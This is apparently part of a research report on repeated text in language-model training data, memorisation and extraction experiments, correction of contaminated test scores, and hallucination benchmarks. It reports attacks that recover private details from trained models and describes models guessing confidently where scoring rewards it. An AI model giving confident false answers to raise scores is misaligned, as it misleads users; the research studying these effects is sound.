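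In the data for *K2-V2*, groups of 1,000 or more documents usually consisted of disclaimers, terms and conditions and similar standard text. Small groups were typically successive versions of one page, such as a staff list edited over the years. The small groups may be more worrying for privacy, because each time a crawler saves a staff list, it adds another copy of real people's details.

### Which figures an audit should report

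An audit should report the share of duplicated tokens, because a share of documents gives a one-line notice the same weight as a whole book. It should also specify whether that share includes every copy or only those beyond the first. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) reports that 73,797 of about 1.08 million volumes from Harvard's library, or 6.9%, had at least one near-duplicate in the collection. Counting only the volumes beyond the first in each group of near-duplicates lowers the figure to 41,366, or 3.8%. The researchers published a list of likely near-duplicates and let users decide what to do with them.

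The share alone says nothing about how many times each passage occurs. Consider two invented corpora, each with 10,000 passages of equal length:

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that occur once | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Repeated passages | 100, with 10 copies each | 1, with 1,000 copies |
| Duplicated share of tokens | 10% | 10% |

If the repeated passages are private letters, a hundred letters are at moderate risk in Corpus A, while one letter is at severe risk in Corpus B. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan et al., 2026) compared corpora like these and found that the number of copies affects a model's performance even when the duplicated share of the corpus is fixed.

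An audit therefore needs to give a repetition count for each passage, or at least the distribution of counts. *LLM360 K2* (2025) calls the number of duplicates for each document "crucial" metadata, and *FineWeb2* recorded the size of each duplicate group when keeping one document from it. These counts are less reliable than the overall share of duplicates. In the Armenian project, two programs with closely matched settings made the same keep-or-remove decision for 99.2% of the documents in a sample, but only 71.9% of the duplicate groups were identical.

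The third essential figure is the near-duplicate threshold, along with the shingle length, the values of r and b, and the scope of the search. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a low share of duplicates means the data has few duplicates or the search missed them.

Readers of removal figures also need to check what the team kept. *UltraData-Code* (2026) reports a 44.05% reduction in a collection of program files, but that figure includes about 472 million files removed earlier for other reasons. The developers also kept half of each group of near-duplicates, so a file with 1,000 near-identical copies would still have 500.

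### Reworded text and repeated passes

Small edits can hide a copy from the passage search. If someone changes one token in each quarter of a 100-token passage, no unchanged run of 50 tokens remains. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) looked for such copies in The Pile, an open training collection. Almost 30% of the duplicated sequences they examined had at least one more copy with up to four tokens replaced. For 10% of sequences, there were as many altered copies as exact ones, so counting only exact copies would miss about half the total. This undercount matters because models also memorise text from altered copies.

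Jaccard overlap can miss a short text reprinted inside a much longer one. A ten-page story and a 200-page anthology that reprints it share only about 5% of their combined text, far below any usual threshold. After removing near-duplicates from the Polish collection, the developers of *Wieszcz-XIX* checked a sample of 2,944 documents for this problem. About 6% had at least half their text in the training portion. The developers also note that a clean transcription of a book and an error-filled scan of another edition share too few exact word sequences for MinHash to match them.

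A full paraphrase may share no shingles with the original. Paraphrases are now common in training data because developers deliberately produce them. For a later stage of training, the *Olmo 3* team used another AI model to rewrite mathematical web pages, producing 5.6 billion tokens, and to turn Wikipedia passages into questions and answers. This rewording repeats facts without repeating passages, so an audit of passages can't measure the singleton rate in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which is based on counts of facts.

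Even a perfect search would count only the copies in the files, but a passage's repetition count also depends on how many times training passes over them. After removing duplicates, the *Olmo 3* team deliberately repeated its best web pages up to seven times, so a passage with three undetected copies could have a repetition count of 21. The team's published figures show that it also repeated mathematical pages. A pool of 34.1 billion tokens supplied 152 billion tokens of training, about four and a half passes on average.

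Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, tested between 4 and 48 passes over small specialist collections. For a model with 520 million weights, the best count tested was 8 for biomedical text and 12 for court opinions, and the best count changed with model size. Developers may therefore repeat the same files a different number of times for different models, so an auditor needs the training plan as well as the data.

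### Models whose training data is undisclosed

All these audits require access to the training data, which the makers of most leading commercial models do not provide. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, interviewed commercial developers for *Artificial Intelligence*, its October 2024 report to Congress. None gave details about their training data beyond the general descriptions in their public documents. Many said the data consisted of publicly available information from the internet, and their documents describe it as proprietary. GAO concluded that it could not evaluate whether the companies' procedures for selecting and cleaning data worked. An expert told GAO that transparency about training data had worsened over time.

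*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) gives the 2023 average as 37, so the fall reversed most of the previous year's gain. The 2025 edition added indicators and companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so some of the fall may come from a harder test and a different group of firms.

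A provider can count duplicates in its own data without publishing the text, and could release the distribution of repetition counts, the search settings and the number of training passes. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a closed model was trained on a private record once or a thousand times, and have to look for signs of repetition in the model's output.

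## Training experiments with planted text

A model may recite a passage that occurs 1,000 times in its training data because of the repetition or because the passage is easy to predict. Heavily copied text is often formulaic, like a software licence, so a model might predict it after far fewer copies. To separate the two effects, researchers train a pair of models on the same text in the same order and plant chosen passages in the data of only one. They also choose the number of copies of each passage at random. Easy and difficult passages are then equally common, on average, at every repetition count, so if the model recalls passages with 64 copies better than passages with 4, the extra copies are the reason.

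### The Hubble models

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) studies planted text using eight open models. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each of the four combinations of model size and token count, there is a standard model and a "perturbed" model, whose training data include the planted passages.

Most planted passages have 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. Those with 0 copies are the negative control. They come from the same sources as the others, but the model never trains on them. Wei and colleagues first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched a planted passage, so that existing copies would not distort the counts. A program then inserted each copy between two ordinary documents. The inserted copies total 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller collection and 0.016% of the larger.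 The perturbed models did as well as the standard ones on general tests.

| Risk | Planted text | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Passages from popular and little-read books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library; Wikipedia articles on recent events; one of two differently worded versions of a sentence | How probable the model finds the passage; which wording it prefers |
| Privacy | Invented biographies with nine details each; cases from the European Court of Human Rights; chats under random usernames | Whether an attacker can recover missing details or identify the user |
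| Inflated test scores | Questions and answers from seven published tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | Accuracy on planted questions compared with unplanted ones |

Planting all three kinds of text in one training run could distort the results if, for example, the test questions affected how well the model memorised the biographies. To check, Wei and colleagues trained three more models with 1 billion weights, each with only one kind of planted text. These models' results matched those of the model trained on all three.

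### Results by number of copies

The simplest measure is the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of a passage. The table gives the chance that this measure ranks a randomly chosen planted passage above a randomly chosen unplanted one, for the model with 8 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Copies | Little-read books | Biographies | MMLU questions |
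|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This measure barely detects a single copy but clearly detects 64. With the 100-billion-token collection, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to raise its probability measurably in the larger model, but word-for-word reproduction became measurable only at 16 copies. The smaller models needed more copies than the larger ones to show the same effects.

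How much an attacker can extract from a model also depends on what they already know. When the prompt contained most of a biography, attacks on the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered the missing details with close to 100% accuracy if the training data had included 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. The plumber's phone number, with its forty copies, would therefore be at high risk from someone who could quote the rest of the directory entry, but at less risk from someone who knew only the name.

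Results for the chats were similarly uneven. Given a username and ten descriptions of people, the models did little better than chance at picking the right description. When they had to match a description to one of ten usernames instead, their best accuracy was 34%, for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing. A test using only the first task would have missed this leak, so Wei and colleagues treat all their results as lower bounds on what the models have memorised.

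For models trained on 100 billion tokens, planting just one copy of test questions raised accuracy on three of the tests. This gain mostly did not extend to unplanted questions from the same tests. WinoGrande asks who or what a sentence refers to. Planting one of its questions in multiple-choice form could even lower accuracy when the same question appeared as a gap to fill, because the model had learned the planted text rather than the skill.

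### Corpus size and time of exposure

The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger collection. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers can "dilute" sensitive text by training on more data. That holds if the number of copies stays fixed, as it did in the experiment. But a larger crawl of the web often collects more copies too, as Fang and colleagues found in DCLM-baseline, the source of Hubble's training text. Dilution is therefore more plausible for a letter posted once than for a directory page that dozens of sites reprint.

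Memorisation also depended on when the passages appeared in training. In six more models with 1 billion weights, Wei and colleagues planted the passages during only one half or one quarter of training. A model trained on them only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while one trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model trained on them throughout.

Wei and colleagues therefore suggest placing sensitive data early in training. A data team can do this only with text it has already identified as sensitive, and it could usually delete that text instead. The advice is more useful for material a developer wants to keep, such as books that improve a model's style and vocabulary but that it should not reproduce verbatim.

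Removing a memory after training is harder. "Unlearning" methods adjust a finished model's weights to erase chosen material. Wei and colleagues tried three of these methods on half of the passages with 256 copies. All three weakened the model's memory of those passages but also damaged its memory of similar passages it was supposed to keep.

### A finer scale of repetition

Hubble's repetition counts rise in large steps. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) used twelve counts between 1 and 128, with 2,810 excerpts from Project Gutenberg books at each. They first measured how predictable each excerpt was to a model trained only on web text, then used the results to balance the twelve groups by predictability.

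The researchers trained two models, each with about 3 billion weights, on roughly 103 billion tokens. One learned from left to right, as usual. The other learned partly by "fill-in-the-middle", in which the training program moves a span from the middle of a document to the end so the model learns to fill gaps. Developers use this method for coding assistants, which often have to insert text between existing lines.

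In the test, the researchers gave each model 100 tokens of an excerpt and calculated the model's probability of producing the next 32 exactly. They counted a span as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. Of roughly 337,000 spans, 3,279 were extractable from the ordinary model and 2,230 from the other. Spans at the start of an excerpt were much easier to extract than those from random positions.

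For the ordinary model, each additional copy increased extraction by less than the one before. For the fill-in-the-middle model, extraction rose slowly at first but roughly in a straight line, and overtook the ordinary model at 128 copies. This is probably because the program cut each copy at a different point, so the model was trained on many partial reconstructions instead of one continuous reading. For longer spans, the ordinary model stayed ahead up to higher copy counts.

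These results make it hard to set a general limit such as "no more than 20 copies", because the risk from 20 copies depends on the training method, the length of the passage that matters and its position in the document.

### Reciting text after its removal

Early experiments gave developers good reason to remove duplicates. Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that doing so reduced copying tenfold, and Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that the number of copies of a passage predicts how often a model regenerates it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* then showed that removing duplicates reduced memorisation of passages that had occurred up to about 100 times in the original data, but not of those that had occurred more often. This may be because the search had missed some near-duplicates.

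Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this possibility directly:

1. They trained a model and gave it the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data.
2. They collected the cases in which it produced the next 25 tokens exactly.
3. They deleted every exact occurrence of those 50-token sequences from the data.
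4. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained and repeated the test.

The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. When the researchers also deleted passages that shared only shorter runs of tokens with a sequence, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the completions therefore depended on altered copies and fragments that the first deletion had left behind. Some of the remaining sequences followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the exact text.

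*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the exact-deletion test on OLMo-2-1B-Exp, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the sequences word for word, although none of them occurred word for word in its training data.

That figure applies to 1,000 sequences that the researchers chose because an otherwise matching model had already memorised them. Many were software licences or standard text such as advertisements for a family-history site. The figure does not mean that a model can recite three-quarters of any text it has never seen. If a private letter occurs once in the training data and nobody has quoted it, deleting that copy removes it completely.

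Deleting exact duplicates is not enough for heavily copied text, because a licence with a different year, or a directory entry with a new line break, can teach the model nearly the same sequence. If a data team deletes exact copies of the plumber's entry and then finds none left, it has tested its deletion program, but not whether the model can still give out the number. The team also needs to search for near-duplicates and then test the trained model.

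The same problem affects any claim that a text was "not in the training data". Liu and colleagues also trained models on altered and overlapping fragments of a chosen passage. The models recited the passage even though it did not count as present under the usual matching rule. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes counting a sequence as part of the training data if the data contain any sequence within a stated distance of it, measured for example by the number of token edits. The result depends on the distance chosen, so an auditor would have to publish that distance.

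### What repetition costs in quality

Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting new text. Chudnovsky and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights on educational web pages. In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents seen once and 10% from a smaller pool of repeated documents. They changed only the size of the pool and the number of repeats.

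Repetition did the most damage when the pool of repeated text was of intermediate size, small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity. A large pool repeated a few times is close to fresh data, and a tiny pool repeated thousands of times takes little capacity to store. For the largest model, which trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, the worst setting was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 155 times.

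The damage looks small on the usual scale. Across the different runs, the worst setting raised the prediction error on new text by between 1.0% and 4.2%. To express this as a cost, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the models without repetition:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

Here L is the prediction error and C is the computation used in training. The curve gives an error of about 2.93 for the largest model without repetition. At the worst repetition setting, the error was about 3.01, which a model without repetition would reach with only 67% of the computation. The repeated tenth of the data had in effect wasted a third of the computation. The curve is so flat here that small differences in error correspond to large differences in computation.

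At the worst setting, the share of computation lost rose with model size, from 19% for the smallest model to 33% for the largest. Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the exact percentages depend on a curve fitted to only six models. They are more confident that the loss peaks at moderate repeat counts.

Other experiments found that some repetition helps. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, repeated specialist collections of code, mathematics, Wikipedia articles and medical text between one and seven times, and filled the rest of each run with web pages seen once. Models predicted new mathematical text best with about five repeats, and the other three kinds of text best with fewer. The best number of repeats hardly depended on the specialist collection's size.

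These results conflict less than they seem to. Chudnovsky and colleagues took their repeated documents from the same source as the rest of the data, so each repeat replaced a new page of the same kind. Li and colleagues repeated scarce material that the web pages could not replace, and judged the models mainly on new text of that scarce kind. They also stopped at seven repeats, far fewer than in the most harmful settings of the other study. Muennighoff and colleagues, whose work Chudnovsky and colleagues summarise, likewise found that up to about four passes over a whole collection did almost no harm.

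The experiments do not settle how the best number of repeats changes with model size. Li and colleagues found that the best number falls as models grow if the training data stay the same size, but rises slightly if the data grow in proportion to the model. Developers usually increase both together, so the second case is closer to practice.

### Repetition and hallucination

If models tend to hallucinate about facts they have seen only once, repeating those facts might reduce hallucination. In a second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns further trained existing language models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with details such as a birth date, a college and an employer. They controlled what share of the biographies appeared only once, which was about 28% in one test.

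The researchers used the biographies in the ordinary way for the first two-thirds of this training of a model called T5-Small. For the last third, they repeated a randomly chosen 5% of the biographies ten times. The hallucination rate, measured here as the share of the model's freely generated statements that were false, fell by about 40%. Miao and Kearns conclude that this result challenges the policy of removing duplicates everywhere.

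The researchers propose that repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated biographies, so it produces those more often and facts it barely knows less often. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate without learning anything about the other people. When the researchers instead asked for a particular person's details, accuracy ended up roughly where it had been before the repetition began. Without the extra copies, accuracy on such questions continued to improve slowly.

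The second measure matters to a user who asks for the schoolteacher's birthday. That user gains nothing if the model has become better at producing other people's birthdays unprompted. Miao and Kearns warn that a model might become biased towards the repeated facts.

The effect also depends on the type of model. T5 models process the whole input with one component and write the output with another. GPT-2 models use a single component to generate text token by token, as most current chatbots do. They hallucinated *more* after late repetition, while early repetition reduced their hallucination rate by 8–10%. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot developer could expect. Repeating examples at both stages brought no improvement in any of the four models tested.

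Even so, the experiment shows a real conflict, because a program that removes duplicates can't distinguish useful facts from private details. Cutting every passage to one copy makes both harder to learn. Adding noise during training to achieve differential privacy has a similar side effect. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles that were new to it, then had it write articles on the same topics. An automated checker compared each claim with the original article.

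| Training | Supported claims, AI topics | Supported claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The differences are modest, and the difference between no noise and ε = 16 on AI topics was not statistically significant. But the models trained with noise made false statements about what they had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. In further experiments, Ramesh and colleagues found that a model trained with noise learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and that under the strictest settings it did not learn the fact even at the highest frequencies they tested.

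One way to ease the conflict is to remove repeated passages while keeping those that state the same facts in different words. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wrote news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about invented events, and trained models on them. Models trained on the varied documents answered questions about the events better than models trained on plain lists of the same facts. The conditions that led a model to recite a document did not necessarily help it learn the facts.

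Rewording does not protect private facts. Wei and colleagues trained two further Hubble models on biographies that were worded differently in each copy. At high repetition counts, an attacker who knew only a person's name could extract more from the larger of these models than from a model trained on identical copies. Varied wording appears to make a fact easier to retrieve with a new prompt, whether or not the fact is private.

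In practice, a data team can handle the two kinds of repetition separately. It can first remove near-duplicates and personal details, then deliberately repeat material it has checked, as the *Olmo 3* team repeated its best web pages. These experiments did not test whether such repetition lowers hallucination in a large chatbot.

### Correcting inflated test scores

Planted text can also help correct test scores inflated by contamination, the leak of test questions into the training data. In OLMo-2-1B-Exp, planting questions with their answers four times raised accuracy on them by about one percentage point, and planting them 144 times raised it by 19 points. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found that much of this gain fades if training continues without the questions, though some effect remained for those planted 144 times.

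Dropping leaked questions from a test may not correct the score if those questions are harder than the rest. Suppose a test has 500 questions, of which 150 have leaked, and the model answers all 150 correctly from memory. It also answers 210 of the other 350 correctly, which is 60%. Its raw score is 360 out of 500, or 72%. If the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, dropping them gives the true score of 60%. But suppose they are harder, and without the leak the model would have got only 45 of them right. Its true score is then 255 out of 500, or 51%, but dropping them still gives 60%.

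Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers plant some test questions on purpose, at known repetition counts. By comparing these with questions they have kept out, developers can learn how a memorised question differs from an unfamiliar one, for instance in the probability the model gives to its text. They can then estimate how likely it is that any other question has leaked. The corrected score is

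score = average of [m × c + (1 − m) × y]

For each question, m is the estimated probability that it leaked, and c is the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak. The value of y is 1 if the model's answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The formula keeps the answers to questions that are probably clean and replaces the answers to leaked questions with an estimate. In the harder case above, with perfect estimates of m and an average c of 0.3 for the leaked questions, the formula gives 51%.

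Wei, Li and colleagues tested the method on the largest pair of Hubble models. They drew sets of 500 questions, 30% of them leaked, and tried to recover the standard model's score from the perturbed model's answers. The formula gave the most accurate results in many, but not all, of the conditions they tried. When the leaked questions were easy, for example, the raw score was often adequate, because the model would have answered them correctly without the leak.

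As few as ten planted examples were enough to calibrate m, and planted Wikipedia passages often worked as well as test questions, so a developer need not give up many test questions. Estimating c was harder. It relied on a second language model to judge each question's difficulty and needed far more examples. The method also had trouble detecting questions that had leaked only once, for the same reason that single copies had almost no detectable effect in the main Hubble results.

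Only the developer can use this correction, because it requires planting text before training. The simulation also removed the random differences between two training runs by taking the answers to clean questions from the standard model, but in practice a developer has only one model.

### Small models and artificial copies

Hubble's largest training run used 500 billion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, were trained on 15 trillion, thirty times as many. Cost is the main obstacle to running these experiments at commercial scale. The Hubble project used 200,000 hours of computation on specialised chips, and a matched pair of commercial models would need many times more. Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the expense by running ten experiments in a single training run, but their largest model had only 2.7 billion weights.

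It is hard to tell how Hubble's thresholds would change for a commercial model, because larger models memorise more from the same number of copies, while larger collections dilute those copies. Extrapolation can fail badly. For example, Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the most damaging number of repeats falls as models grow. If that trend continued, the number would reach one at about 60 billion weights, where a most damaging number no longer makes sense. They caution against using the trend for exact predictions about very large models.

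Small models may also be poor predictors of what a larger model will memorise. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which partly trained versions of a model predicted its final memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models did. A developer could therefore plant harmless passages in its training data and test the model at intervals during training, while there is still time to change the remaining data.

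The planted text is also more regular than the duplicates in real collections. Hubble's main biographies follow a template, and their copies are identical and spread at random through training. Real copies of a staff list differ in small ways, may arrive together when a developer adds a new crawl, and appear alongside other pages about the same people. Those pages could make a private detail easier to retrieve, as the reworded biographies did. The Hubble models also had no post-training or output filters, which can change what a finished chatbot discloses.

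## Question and summary tests: counting false statements

Tests of finished chatbots reflect the effects of post-training, and anyone with access to a model can run them. In some tests, the model answers short questions from memory. Others check each claim in a long answer separately, or compare an answer with a document supplied with the question.

### Short questions answered from memory

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 factual questions, such as in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Each question has a single short answer, and the question writers kept only those that OpenAI's models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. A second language model, the grader, compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. When Kalai and colleagues ran the test in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71%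 of the questions correctly, compared with 49% for both GPT-5 and Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, released a harder test in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the poor ones. For example, one question was about which case addressed "remoteness of damage" in contract law. Many cases fitted that wording, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped another question, about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because the question tested knowledge of one web page. To make sure the questions were difficult, the firm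 also tried them on models from several companies.

The models answer without web search or documents. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The grader sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heat content of a type of coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

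If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three measures are:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that abstains on every question gets 0. The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures how a model behaves when it can't answer correctly.

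### Two models on 100 questions

These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose that, on 100 questions, model A answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly and abstains on 20, while model B answers 40 correctly and 6 wrongly and abstains on 54.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | A |
| Net score | 40 | 34 | A |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 20% | 6% | B |
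| Wrong answers, as a share of attempted questions | 25% | 13% | B |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 50% | 10% | B |

Model A's hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, and model B's is 6 out of 60. Someone who checks every answer before using it may prefer model A because it gives 20 more correct answers, but someone who doesn't check them has more reason to choose model B, which makes 14 fewer errors.

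A combined score can hide this difference. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Model A would earn 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its hallucination rate, and model B would earn 4 and 4.5, so both would get a total of 8.5 points.

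### AA-Omniscience results from 2025 to late 2026

When the test came out, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. The accuracy figures alone would have suggested a different order:

| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Approximate net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 |
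| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | −10 |

The net scores in the table follow from the other two columns, except Claude 4.1 Opus's, which is the published figure rounded. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 answered about half of all the questions wrongly and Grok 4 about 39%. The small model Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 but had a better net score. Artificial Analysis reported in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

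Scores rose quickly in 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that the improvement had not reduced accuracy. GPT-6 Astra took the lead on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the original test with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

In October 2026 the firm replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It took out questions that had become too easy to separate the models, along with the 600 that it had published in 2025. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The leaders in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are:

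| Measure | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 67 | Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) |
| Accuracy | 79% | Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) |
| Hallucination rate | 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) |

The firm scored the same models on both versions, and most had a lower net score on version 1.1, which it attributes to the change of questions. In the earlier example, suppose 30 of the 100 questions were so easy that both models got them right. Removing those leaves model A with 30 correct and 20 wrong answers out of 70, so its net score drops from 40 to 14. Model B's drops from 34 to 6. Their hallucination rates stay at 50% and 10%, because that calculation excludes correct answers. The new and corrected questions could move the rates in either direction.

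This also helps with comparing scores across versions, which the firm advises against doing directly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on version 1.1, 24 points above Fable 5.1's score on the original test. Most models lost points when the test changed, so easier questions probably don't explain the gain, though its size is uncertain.

Claude Fable 5.2 also resembles model A. If 79% of its answers are correct and its net score is 67, about 12% must be wrong, which leaves roughly 9% on which it abstained or was partially correct. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Although it has the best net score, it still gives a wrong answer on more than half of the questions it does not get right, which make up about 21% of the total.

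### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Model B could raise its accuracy without learning anything, by guessing on the 54 questions it now declines. If 5 of the guesses were right, its accuracy would rise from 40% to 45%, but its wrong answers would increase from 6 to 55.

Kalai and colleagues prove that on any test where a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, an answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The best strategy is therefore to always answer, however unsure the model is, as on a school exam that doesn't deduct marks for errors.

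They illustrate the effect with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. In the first two rows below, the prompt did not explain how the test was scored. In the last two, it explained that only correct answers earned credit and advised a best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
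| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When given only the question, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, which shows that the older model's lead had come from guessing more often.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential tests, including tests of programming, mathematics and general knowledge. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score below a hallucination, because a reply that does not help the user should get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing factual errors can get 5 or 6.

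One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This doesn't count hallucinations either, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

Developers use headline scores to choose between versions of a model, so these scoring rules affect which versions reach users. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more specialised hallucination tests will have little effect while most of the prominent tests reward guessing. A developer whose new version abstains more will see its published scores fall on nearly all of the prominent tests.

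### Penalties and the threshold for answering

Deducting marks for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose best answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

points if it gives that answer. This is more than the 0 points for abstaining when p(1 + L) is greater than L, that is, when

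p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The AA-Omniscience net score has a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The table gives the threshold for other penalties, with the total scores of models A and B.

| Penalty L | Answer if more likely to be right than | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 34 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 22 |
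| 9 | 90% | −120 | −14 |

The two models tie at a penalty of about 1.43, and above that model B scores higher. At a penalty of 9, a model that declined every question would outscore both.

A test can produce the same threshold by giving partial credit for abstaining. If an abstention earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns none, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

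No single penalty for errors suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose an *open rubric*, in which the prompt states the scoring rule along with the question. A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. Under a closed rubric, the prompt does not mention scoring, so the model has to infer how cautious to be.

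### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would make a known remedy for hallucination look better to developers. The remedy relies on the fact that guesses tend to vary, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday did:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

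They ran this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. Each cell in the table shows the score without the remedy, then with it. Accuracy is in per cent, and the net score uses a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Net score, closed rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Net score, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
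| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

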